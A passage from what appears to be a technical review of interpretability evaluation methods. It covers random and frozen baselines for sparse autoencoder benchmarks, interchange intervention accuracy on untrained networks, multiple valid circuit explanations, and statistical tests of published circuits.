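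When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The researchers then varied how often features appeared, from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. Three of the four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance and recovered 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% of the features.

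This shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. It is weaker evidence about how often SAEs find the right ones in a language model, because the artificial problem is very hard. Suppose every active feature has a strength of 1. The dot product of x with an active feature's direction is then 1 plus interference from the other active features, which has a standard deviation of about 0.44. For an inactive feature, the dot product is just interference of about the same size. Roughly 10 of the 20 active features will have a dot product above 1, but so will about 40 of the 3,180 inactive ones. Even an encoder that had the true directions would often activate the wrong latents.

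The researchers also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest decoder vector was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others, although all four explained at least 77% of the variance. TopK's advantage did not hold on a real language model, where damaged TopK SAEs again scored close to ordinary ones.

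### Rebuilding activations from random directions

For the main experiments, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents for 2,304-dimensional activations. The table shows results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 latents active on average. Each number is a mean over three random seeds.

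| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Explained variance is the R² of the reconstructed activations. A value of 0.570 from random decoder vectors may look surprisingly high, but a large enough set of random vectors can approximate anything. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random vectors is typically about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. The best of 73,728 random vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with a given target. Using that vector removes 0.09², or 0.8%, of the target's squared length. If one could search for the best vector again at each step, 160 steps would leave

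(1 − 0.09²)¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.27

of the squared length, so 73% would be explained. An SAE's encoder has to choose all its latents at once and does worse than this.

The frozen decoder in the table also depended partly on the data. The researchers drew its vectors to match the covariance of the real activations, which favors the directions in which activations vary most. A frozen decoder with vectors drawn evenly from all directions explained only 0.430 of the variance.

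### How the other benchmarks work

The auto-interpretability test is a variant of the detection test that Heap and colleagues used, with GPT-4o-mini in place of Llama. It scores each of 200 random latents per SAE by how accurately GPT-4o-mini distinguishes 50 activating excerpts from 50 random ones.

Sparse probing tests whether single latents correspond to recognizable concepts, such as a profession, a programming language or the topic of a news story. For each concept, researchers find the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. They train a linear probe on that latent alone, or on the top five. Random guessing would score 0.50.

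Causal editing tests whether replacing latents can change one fact without changing others. The benchmark, RAVEL, is part of the widely used SAEBench collection, as is sparse probing. For example, researchers encode the word "Paris" in a sentence with the SAE, replace some of its latent activations with those for "Tokyo", and put the decoded result back into the model. They train a mask to choose which latents to replace. If the aim is to change the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The "cause" score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the "isolation" score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The reported score is the average of the two.

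### Benchmarks that never use the decoder

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested SAEBench by damaging an SAE that Google had trained and released for the same layer of Gemma. He shuffled its decoder vectors among the latents, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but added another latent's direction. He also made a fully random SAE with the same average number of active latents.

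| Benchmark | Released SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change sparse probing or auto-interpretability scores, because both depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of the usual handful showed the same pattern.

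The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so freezing the decoder isn't a destructive perturbation for these two benchmarks. The relevant null is the SAE with a frozen encoder, and both scores fell further for it than for the frozen-decoder SAE. It had the lowest single-latent probing score in the BatchTopK results on layer 12. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for auto-interpretability, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The soft-frozen SAE came close to that average, at 0.88.

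Korznikov and colleagues point out that all their baselines beat chance on probing, but even a random encoder can do that because the benchmark picks the best of tens of thousands of latents. Suppose a concept separates two groups of texts by ten standard deviations along its ideal direction, with equal noise in every direction. The best random encoder vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with that direction, so it separates the groups by 0.9 standard deviations, which is enough for 67% accuracy.

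With five latents, the frozen encoder scored 0.731, close to the 0.744 that Chanin measured for a random SAE on a slightly different set of tasks. If an untrained encoder scores about 0.73, the frozen decoder's 0.797 is a little more than halfway from there to the trained SAE's 0.849. The soft-frozen SAE, at 0.723, did no better than the random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues report a 6% gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline, but this is a percentage of the whole score, most of which a random encoder also achieves.

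Some of the single-latent differences are also close to the benchmark's noise. When Chanin ran the usual single-latent test repeatedly on one SAE, the scores varied so much that a gap between two single runs would have to be at least 0.035 to indicate a real difference. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029, although it was averaged over three seeds, which makes it somewhat more reliable than a gap between single runs. The version of the test with 113 datasets requires a gap of only 0.004, so it would give a clearer comparison.

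Chanin also found evidence in favor of sparse probing. On artificial data, SAEs with better single-latent probing scores tended to have decoder vectors closer to the true features, with a rank correlation of 0.70. So the benchmark measures something relevant, though it can't directly detect damage to the decoder.

### An editing score with a floor near 0.5

Unlike the other two benchmarks, causal editing uses both halves of the SAE, so a frozen decoder should lower the score. For BatchTopK SAEs, it lowered the score from 0.720 to 0.554 on layer 12 of Gemma. On the other two layers, even the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored only a little above 0.5.

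| Version | Gemma, layer 12 | Gemma, layer 19 | Llama, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.554 | 0.493 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |

This is probably because the score averages a cause score and an isolation score. An edit that does nothing never changes the intended fact, so its cause score is about 0. It also leaves every other fact alone, so its isolation score is about 1, and the average is about 0.5.

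One failed SAE in the Llama results supports this reading. A JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, so its latents apparently carried no information. Yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The near-equal scores on these two layers mean hardly any edit worked, with or without training. The model may already have passed the relevant facts from the city's name to later words by these layers, so changing the name would be ineffective.

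A score can also fall below 0.5 if the edit damages the other facts, as in Chanin's test with the shuffled decoder. The benchmark can therefore detect a bad SAE on layer 12, and only the results from that layer are much evidence of whether learned directions matter for editing.

### Which baselines lose to a trained SAE

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the baselines. Each benchmark had 30 comparisons, covering two designs, three layers and five damaged versions. The three baselines gave five versions because the researchers drew the fully frozen vectors in two ways, evenly from all directions and according to the covariance of the activations. Trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on single-latent probing and 20 on editing. These counts come from the significance marks in the published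 results, and the table breaks them down by baseline.

| Baseline | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-frozen decoder | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Frozen decoder | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Frozen encoder | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

On editing, trained SAEs beat the fully frozen versions in 20 of 24 comparisons, even though little difference was possible on two of the three layers. All four exceptions came from JumpReLU on layer 19. Only the soft-frozen decoder consistently scored about as well as the trained SAEs.

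The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two SAEs perform equally, especially with three seeds. On layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 on probing and the soft-frozen one scored 0.758, but this gap was not statistically significant.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can still learn

The claim about editing therefore depends on whether the soft-frozen decoder is really close to random. Korznikov and colleagues support this with a probability bound. For a decoder vector to turn all the way to a feature's direction, the feature must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the vector's random start. In n dimensions, with m decoder vectors, the probability that any of them starts close enough is at most

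m · exp(−0.8²n/2),

which is about 10⁻³¹⁵ for n = 2,304 and m = 73,728. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must get its good scores without learning meaningful directions.

The bound is correct, but a decoder vector can learn a lot without reaching the feature exactly. The following estimates are inferences from the published settings. A random start s is almost perpendicular to any particular feature f. If the vector turns toward f as far as the limit allows, it becomes

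d = 0.8s + 0.6f,

and its cosine similarity with f is 0.6. Two random vectors typically have a similarity of only 0.02, so this is about 29 times the chance value. The closest of the 73,728 starts, with a similarity of 0.09, could reach 0.67.

Both values are below 0.8, the synthetic test's threshold for recovery. To reach 0.8, a decoder vector would have to start with a cosine similarity of at least 0.28 to the feature, and the probability that the SAE has such a vector is below 10⁻³⁴. So the soft-frozen decoder can't recover features by that standard, but its vectors can learn to reach cosine similarities well above 0.5.

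Several latents together can do better still. If k latents with different random starts all turn toward f, their shared parts add up while their random parts partly cancel. The cosine similarity of their sum with f is about

0.6 / √(0.36 + 0.64/k),

or 0.92 for ten latents. The editing benchmark replaces a whole set of latents, so it can benefit from such groups. The encoder is also free to learn when each latent should be active.

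The researchers tested tighter limits and found that probing and editing scores stayed fairly stable, which they took as further evidence that the benchmarks are insensitive. The table also includes the fully frozen decoder, whose vectors are drawn uniformly from all directions, like those of the soft-frozen versions. The second column shows the highest similarity a decoder vector can reach with a feature perpendicular to the vector's initial direction.

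| Required similarity to start | Possible similarity to feature | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Explained variance and editing scores both drop most at the last step, when the decoder is fully frozen. This would be expected if editing depends on learned directions but the decoder only has to move modestly toward them. Probing scores don't follow this pattern, which fits Chanin's finding that probing doesn't use the decoder.

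The results also count somewhat against the idea that SAEs barely move from their random starts. The trained and soft-frozen SAEs had the same starting weights and saw the same data in the same order. If the trained SAE's decoder vectors had all stayed within the 0.8 limit, the limit would have had no effect and the two SAEs would have ended up identical. But the trained SAE explained noticeably more variance, so at least some of its vectors must have turned further than the limit allows.

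### Random dictionaries in later studies

Korznikov and colleagues narrowed the conclusion of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* between versions. The February 2026 preprint concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML 2026 abstract concludes that current metrics can't certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. Some later papers summarize the result too broadly. For example, *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites it as showing that random directions match trained SAEs on causal editing, but the fully frozen decoder did not match them on that task.

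That study did, however, make good use of a random baseline. It found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example answers, changes the activity of SAE latents in a recognizable way. When the researchers replaced the SAE with random directions, the signal was just as strong (16.4 standard deviations from the null, compared with 15.9 for the trained SAE). They concluded that the result wasn't evidence about the trained SAE's features, though they tried only one set of random directions.

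In other work, trained latents were clearly better. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared SAE latents, neurons and random directions as inputs for predictions about clinical trials. It tested each one on passages written to match its name, and then on passages written for a different one. On the mismatched passages, SAE latents scored 2–4%, while neurons and random directions scored 36–66% because they are active on almost any text. The statistical model for predicting sample size kept 107 SAE latents, compared with 408 random directions.

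How an effect is measured can reverse a comparison with a random baseline. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) measured how much a language model's predictions change when one latent is switched off. He compared the rarest latents of a trained SAE with equally rare latents of a random one. The trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones in the raw measurements, but 1.69 times the effect once he divided each effect by the size of the change to the activations.

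Noël also trained six SAEs from the same random start, including two with soft-frozen decoders, at limits of 0.80 and 0.90. Researchers usually measure a latent's effect at the token where it is most active, but any two of these SAEs agreed on that token for only about 14% of latents in Gemma-2-2B. When he measured all six at the same tokens, they ranked the latents by effect almost identically, so holding the decoder near its random start had little influence on which latents had the largest effects. This comparison covers only latents that were active at the same tokens in every SAE, about half of those he tested.

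A test of whether SAEs find the same features from different random starts can separate trained SAEs from frozen ones much more sharply. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on image networks from different random starts and matched each latent in one SAE with the latent in another whose decoder vector was most similar overall. Li then removed each latent and its match in turn, and the pair passed if both removals changed the network's output in nearly the same way. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pairs passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, even though these SAEs explained 81–86% of the variance in the two settings with 6,144 latents.

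The frozen decoder is an easy null for this test, since random vectors from different starts would match only by chance. Li's formula for how much the two latents' contributions differ at the edited layer implies that they can meet the same tolerance there only if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.87. Soft-frozen decoders would be a harder null, but they would probably fail too. If two decoder vectors with unrelated starts both turned as far toward the same feature as soft-freezing allows, their cosine similarity would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

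## Causal alignment and circuit scores on untrained networks

Causal methods change a network's internal states and check whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) got a perfect causal score when they matched untrained language models to an algorithm. Researchers had expected causal methods to avoid the problem with probes, which can score well by reading information that the network never uses. Causal scores can also fail to distinguish between circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly perform a task, because several incompatible circuits can all score perfectly.

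### Swapping a state between two inputs

Suppose a network receives three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs whether a + b is greater than c. A researcher proposes that the network first computes a + b, holds the sum in a certain group of neurons, and then compares that sum with c. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, called the base and the source.

| Input | a | b | c | Sum | Answer |
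|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | No |
| Source | 6 | 4 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Base with the source's sum | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 | Yes |

The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations of those neurons. The researcher then runs it on the base, overwrites the same neurons with the recorded activations, and lets the later layers finish. If the explanation is right, the answer should change from no to yes, because 10 is greater than 7. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of N such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

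IIA = (1/N) Σₖ 1[network's answer after swap k = algorithm's answer after swap k],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

An IIA of 0.5 can be worthless, because if half of the swaps should change the answer, swaps that do nothing to an accurate network will still match the algorithm in the other half. Similarly, an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on the causal editing benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that a high average can hide a pattern in the failures. With an IIA of 0.9, the explanation might fail on scattered inputs or on every input with a negative number.

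Swaps can still reveal things that ordinary accuracy can't. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examined 50 networks small enough for every permitted intervention to be tested. Accuracy on new images of the usual kind could not show which causal model a network followed, even where the intended model mispredicted the outcomes of 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

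### Learning where to make the swap

A network may spread the sum over many neurons that also hold other information, so swapping whole neurons could fail even if the explanation is right. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, therefore looks for coordinates that separate the sum from the other information. An alignment map φ converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates, and it must be reversible so that nothing is lost. The researcher assigns some of the new coordinates to the sum, replaces their values in φ(base) with those in φ(source), and applies φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations.

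The search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains φ so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. It then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs. Training therefore improves the agreement that IIA measures, and how much it can do so depends on the kind of map allowed for φ. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each swap replaces whole neurons. The linear map rotates or reflects the coordinates. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network.

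### Why a flexible map can match any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that some reversible map gives a perfect IIA for any algorithm that solves the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that produce it.
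- The network has enough layers and neurons to arrange the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Pimentel and colleagues used the second condition to argue that activations contain as much information as the input. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, untrained transformers satisfy this condition with probability 1. The third condition can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

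The proof constructs the map φ directly, so that the hidden states of any two ordinary inputs differ in every coordinate. Any single coordinate therefore identifies the whole input. In the example, the coordinate assigned to the sum identifies (6, 4, 1) after the swap, while a spare coordinate still identifies (2, 3, 7). No ordinary input produces this combination, so the proof can let φ⁻¹ return any activations for it. The two coordinates are enough to work out that the algorithm would compare 10 with 7 and answer yes, so the proof defines φ⁻¹ to return activations from which the later layers produce "yes".

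The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Because a neural network is continuous, all activations close enough to them give the same answer. There are therefore always enough unused activations to assign a different one to each combination, which keeps the map reversible.

The map contains the addition and the comparison, so the network doesn't need to compute a sum anywhere. The network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable and turn the chosen activations into an answer.

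This proves that a map exists, but not that training can find one or that a trained map would work on new inputs. The fifth condition also excludes most untrained networks, because it requires the algorithm and the network to agree even without a swap. Experiments are needed to determine whether untrained networks can get high scores in practice.

### High scores on untrained networks

The first experiments used a small network with three layers of 16 units. Its input was four lists of numbers, and its task was to output whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality separately, then compares the two results.

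With linear maps, IIA on the trained network fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work, which might suggest that the network keeps the two equalities in its earlier layers. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so this apparent evidence about location disappeared. On an untrained network, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

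One algorithm copies the first list and computes everything else in a single step. Its IIA was only about 50% with every map, although a perfect map should exist if the theorem's conditions hold. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly, but reached no more than 55% on a training set of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues concluded that their map was too small to represent the complicated function in the proof. A low IIA can therefore reflect the limits of the map as well as the network.

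The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads about Juana and Kristi, then "Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. It answers with the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time.

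With a non-linear map at the middle layer, the untrained models of all four sizes had an IIA of essentially 100%. The two smallest models never learned the task, and training lowered their IIA. Anyone using IIA to identify which of these models implemented the algorithm would have picked the untrained ones.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training progressed. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

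The new test sentences in these experiments reused names the map had already seen. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model on unseen names, they found no successful alignment for the untrained version, while for the trained version the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. The untrained model's high score therefore seems to depend on the map learning what to do with particular names. Testing on unseen names distinguished the trained model from the untrained one even with a flexible map, but this comparison covers one task and one layer of one model.

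A failed search is also weak evidence that a model doesn't implement an algorithm. When the researchers repeated the work on five separately trained copies of the largest model, they found no good alignment for one copy that had learned the task, and suspected that they had trained the map poorly. In the smallest model, the map didn't improve for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly, so stopping training earlier would have produced a low score.

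### What a restriction to linear maps costs

Allowing only linear maps makes a high score harder to get, because a rotation can't look up two inputs and compute the answer. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites the result of Sutter and colleagues as a reason to use a linear map. But a correct explanation could get a low IIA if the network stores the relevant variable in a way that a linear map can't isolate.

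Sutter and colleagues cite some evidence against this assumption. Studies have found that recurrent networks use non-linear representations and that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The circle is weaker evidence because it lies in a plane that a linear map could still pick out. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear map gives the more truthful picture of the Pythia models, because its IIA follows the models' performance, but they say they can't justify this formally. If IIA is only trustworthy when representations are linear, using it to show that they are linear would assume the conclusion.

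The dispute closely resembles the one about flexible probes, and some of the same remedies apply. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal methods in their benchmark CausalGym. A linear map needs such controls too, because in the Pythia experiments its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. Earlier studies had also sometimes found above-chance scores on random networks.

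*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several nulls that take little compute, including a random rotation of the activations at the layer under study. For IIA, the rotation is useful only if the researcher keeps the original map. A linear map retrained on the rotated coordinates can undo the rotation, so the score should stay the same. Randomizing the weights is a better null for a learned map, as long as the researcher also repeats the search for the map.

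Larger samples wouldn't show whether an IIA score comes from the network or from the map. Researchers estimate IIA from a limited number of swaps, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes "anytime-valid" evaluation, which accounts for sampling error no matter when the researcher stops testing. This can show that a score of 100% isn't luck, but it has the same limitation as a larger sample.

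### Two pathways and two perfect circuits

Circuit researchers try to identify which parts of a network perform a task. They usually score a circuit's faithfulness by disabling everything outside it and measuring how closely its output matches the full network's. They disable a component by setting its activations to zero or replacing them with activations from another input.

A perfect score may not single out one circuit if a network has redundant pathways. Suppose the input x is 0 or 1, pathways A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them carries a 1. If a researcher sets B to zero, the output still equals x because A carries it. The circuit containing only A is therefore perfectly faithful, and likewise the circuit containing only B. Both circuits are the same size, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't help a researcher choose between them.

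*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this situation overdetermination, because each pathway alone would produce the behavior. In the paper's minimal example, a symmetry of the model also swaps the two smallest explanations. Redundancy also occurs in real language models, where disabling one component can leave the behavior unchanged because others compensate.

Interchange interventions are more informative here. If only A carried x to the output, replacing A's value with its value on the source input would always make the output equal the source's x. The table shows the result for every pair of inputs.

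| Base x | Source x | Prediction if only A matters | Network's output after swapping A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row is wrong because B still carries the base's 1. Swapping A alone gives an IIA of 0.75, whereas swapping A and B together gives 1. The swap reveals the second pathway, which the faithfulness score did not reveal. However, IIA measures one explanation at a time, and a perfect score for one doesn't rule out a perfect score for another.

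### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

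They also worked in the opposite order, proposing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to assign an algorithm's steps to neurons with perfect IIA. The search assigned steps directly to groups of neurons instead of training an alignment map, so allowing only linear maps would not have removed the ambiguity.

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In another XOR network the researchers describe, one valid formula labels a neuron "not both" and a second labels the same neuron "both". The second formula compensates by reversing other labels, so the two describe the same computation. But each formula can also assign one step to either of two neurons, and those assignments do disagree about where the step takes place.

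The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease stopped being significant after four gates.

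Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This is less worrying than the result on untrained Pythia models, because these networks did compute the function being explained. The main lesson is that a network can have more than one valid explanation, and the evidence for it comes mostly from toy networks. The largest test used a network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

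A researcher who wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, since several could work equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where two formulations of mechanics give the same predictions. But a researcher who reports *the* circuit for a task is claiming that it is unique, and a perfect score doesn't support that claim.

### Testing published circuits against random ones

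Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six known circuits through formal tests. Two came from Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into a transformer, so their correct circuits are known. The other four came from trained language models:

- The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" after "Dursley" has appeared.
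- The IOI circuit performs the name task described above.
- The greater-than circuit completes a phrase like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

An ideal circuit would pass three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on 40 to 60% of examples. In the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and check that the remaining model's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's. In the minimality test, every connection in the circuit should matter. To measure the effect of removing an unnecessary connection, they add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the added connections.

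| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Tracr results show that a correct circuit can pass all three tests. The tests are strict, so a circuit that fails can still be useful, but a failure can reveal a specific fault. For example, the researchers removed about half of the connections from the greater-than circuit and about 20% from the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss one.

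Two easier tests compare a circuit with random circuits from the same model. The researchers built 100 random circuits at each size by joining random paths from input to output. All four discovered circuits did well on faithfulness. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than those with 30%.

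The other comparison measures the damage from removing a circuit. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit no longer passed this test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

The removal score also gave a strange result on the IOI and greater-than tasks, where removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar input with key words changed, but not when they set the activations to zero. The choice of replacement therefore affects a circuit's score, just as the choice of filler affects deletion scores for saliency maps.

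Random circuits are a fairly easy null to beat on faithfulness because, unlike the original researchers' circuits, they weren't selected for reproducing the model's behavior. Beating them shows that a circuit is more faithful than an arbitrary part of the trained model, but not that the search would fail to find a faithful circuit if there were no mechanism. To test that, researchers would have to run the same search on a model with random weights and measure how faithful its best circuit is.

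## Why the insensitivity went unnoticed

The table shows what researchers destroyed in each case and how the score responded. "Partial" means the score responded clearly in some settings and weakly or not at all in others.

| Case | What researchers destroyed | What they watched | Did it move? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | The network's trained weights | Similarity to the original map | Partial: gradient maps changed, Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did | The image's outlines reach the map without training |
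| Scores for feature attributions | The link between feature values and their effects | Six metrics | Partial: faithfulness correlation got worse, infidelity usually improved | Some metrics depend mainly on the size or spread of the importance values |
| Probes on untrained networks | The network's trained weights | Probe accuracy | Partial: a 0.3-point drop for tense, 10 points for the sequence of phrases | The input words already carry much of the answer |
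| Probes with random labels | The labels' link to grammar | Probe accuracy | Partial: a 26-point drop for a linear probe, 4.5 for a large one | The probe can memorize a label for each word |
| Neuron descriptions | The correctness of the concept labels, by adding false ones | Recall | No | Recall covers only the inputs that activate the neuron |
| Neuron descriptions | The same | Correlation on top-and-random samples | Partial: it fell for 60% of real units | The sample contains few inputs that could expose a false label |
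| Descriptions of SAE latents | The transformer's trained weights | Auto-interpretability score | Partial: a gap in the smallest models, little or none in the largest | The latents follow token identity, which needs no training |
| SAE benchmarks | Learning in the encoder or decoder | Sparse probing and causal editing | Partial: clear drops for some frozen SAEs, almost none for others | The benchmark picks the best of many latents, and a partly frozen SAE can still learn |
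| Causal alignment | The network's trained weights | Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) | Partial: no drop with a flexible map and familiar names, a large drop with new names | The alignment map can work out the answer |

Recall is the only score in the table that never fell. The others all responded under some conditions, so a researcher who tested a score under one of those conditions would have seen it pass. The result can even depend on the dataset. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the weight-randomization test on eight saliency methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Five methods failed on one medical dataset, but only two failed on the other.

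### Why high scores seemed convincing

Few researchers would think to test a map that highlights what they would have highlighted themselves. The Guided Backpropagation maps of bone X-rays, for example, looked equally sensible whether or not the network had been trained. Inspecting a map also can't show where a fault lies, because a strange map may come from a network that learned something strange or from a bad explanation method (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*).

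A saliency map that looks right may not help people understand the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe two studies that tested this. In the first, saliency maps didn't improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about pictures. In the second, the maps helped people only slightly in predicting the network's output for new images.

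Researchers also used chance as the null for their scores. In the place-name experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes on the model's word vectors beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations. No layer had combined any words at that point, so the margin is not evidence about what the layers compute, and the relevant comparison was with random layers.

### Why the scores stayed high

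In several cases, the score depended on information that was already in the input. For example, a control by Heap and colleagues showed that description scores required consistent token embeddings but not trained weights.

A fitted part, such as a probe, an alignment map or an SAE's dictionary of decoder vectors, can be flexible enough to supply the answer itself. For example, the map that gave the largest untrained Pythia model a perfect IIA had apparently learned what to do with particular names. Simplifying the fitted part doesn't help when the input reveals the answer. Even linear probes on randomized BERT models predicted sentiment far better than chance.

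Averages can hide errors on rare concepts. Accuracy is still 99.9% when half the labels for a typical ImageNet class are wrong, because every image counts equally.

Scoring mainly the most active examples hides errors in a different way. When Oikarinen and colleagues added false labels, correlation fell for almost all real units on the whole dataset, but for only about 60% on top-and-random samples. Both tests used the same metric and added false labels in the same way, so the difference comes from the sampling.

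The last cause is choosing the best of many thousands of units. If 73,728 useless units have scores that follow a bell curve, the best will typically score about 4.3 standard deviations above the average. How to interpret that score depends on why the scores vary.

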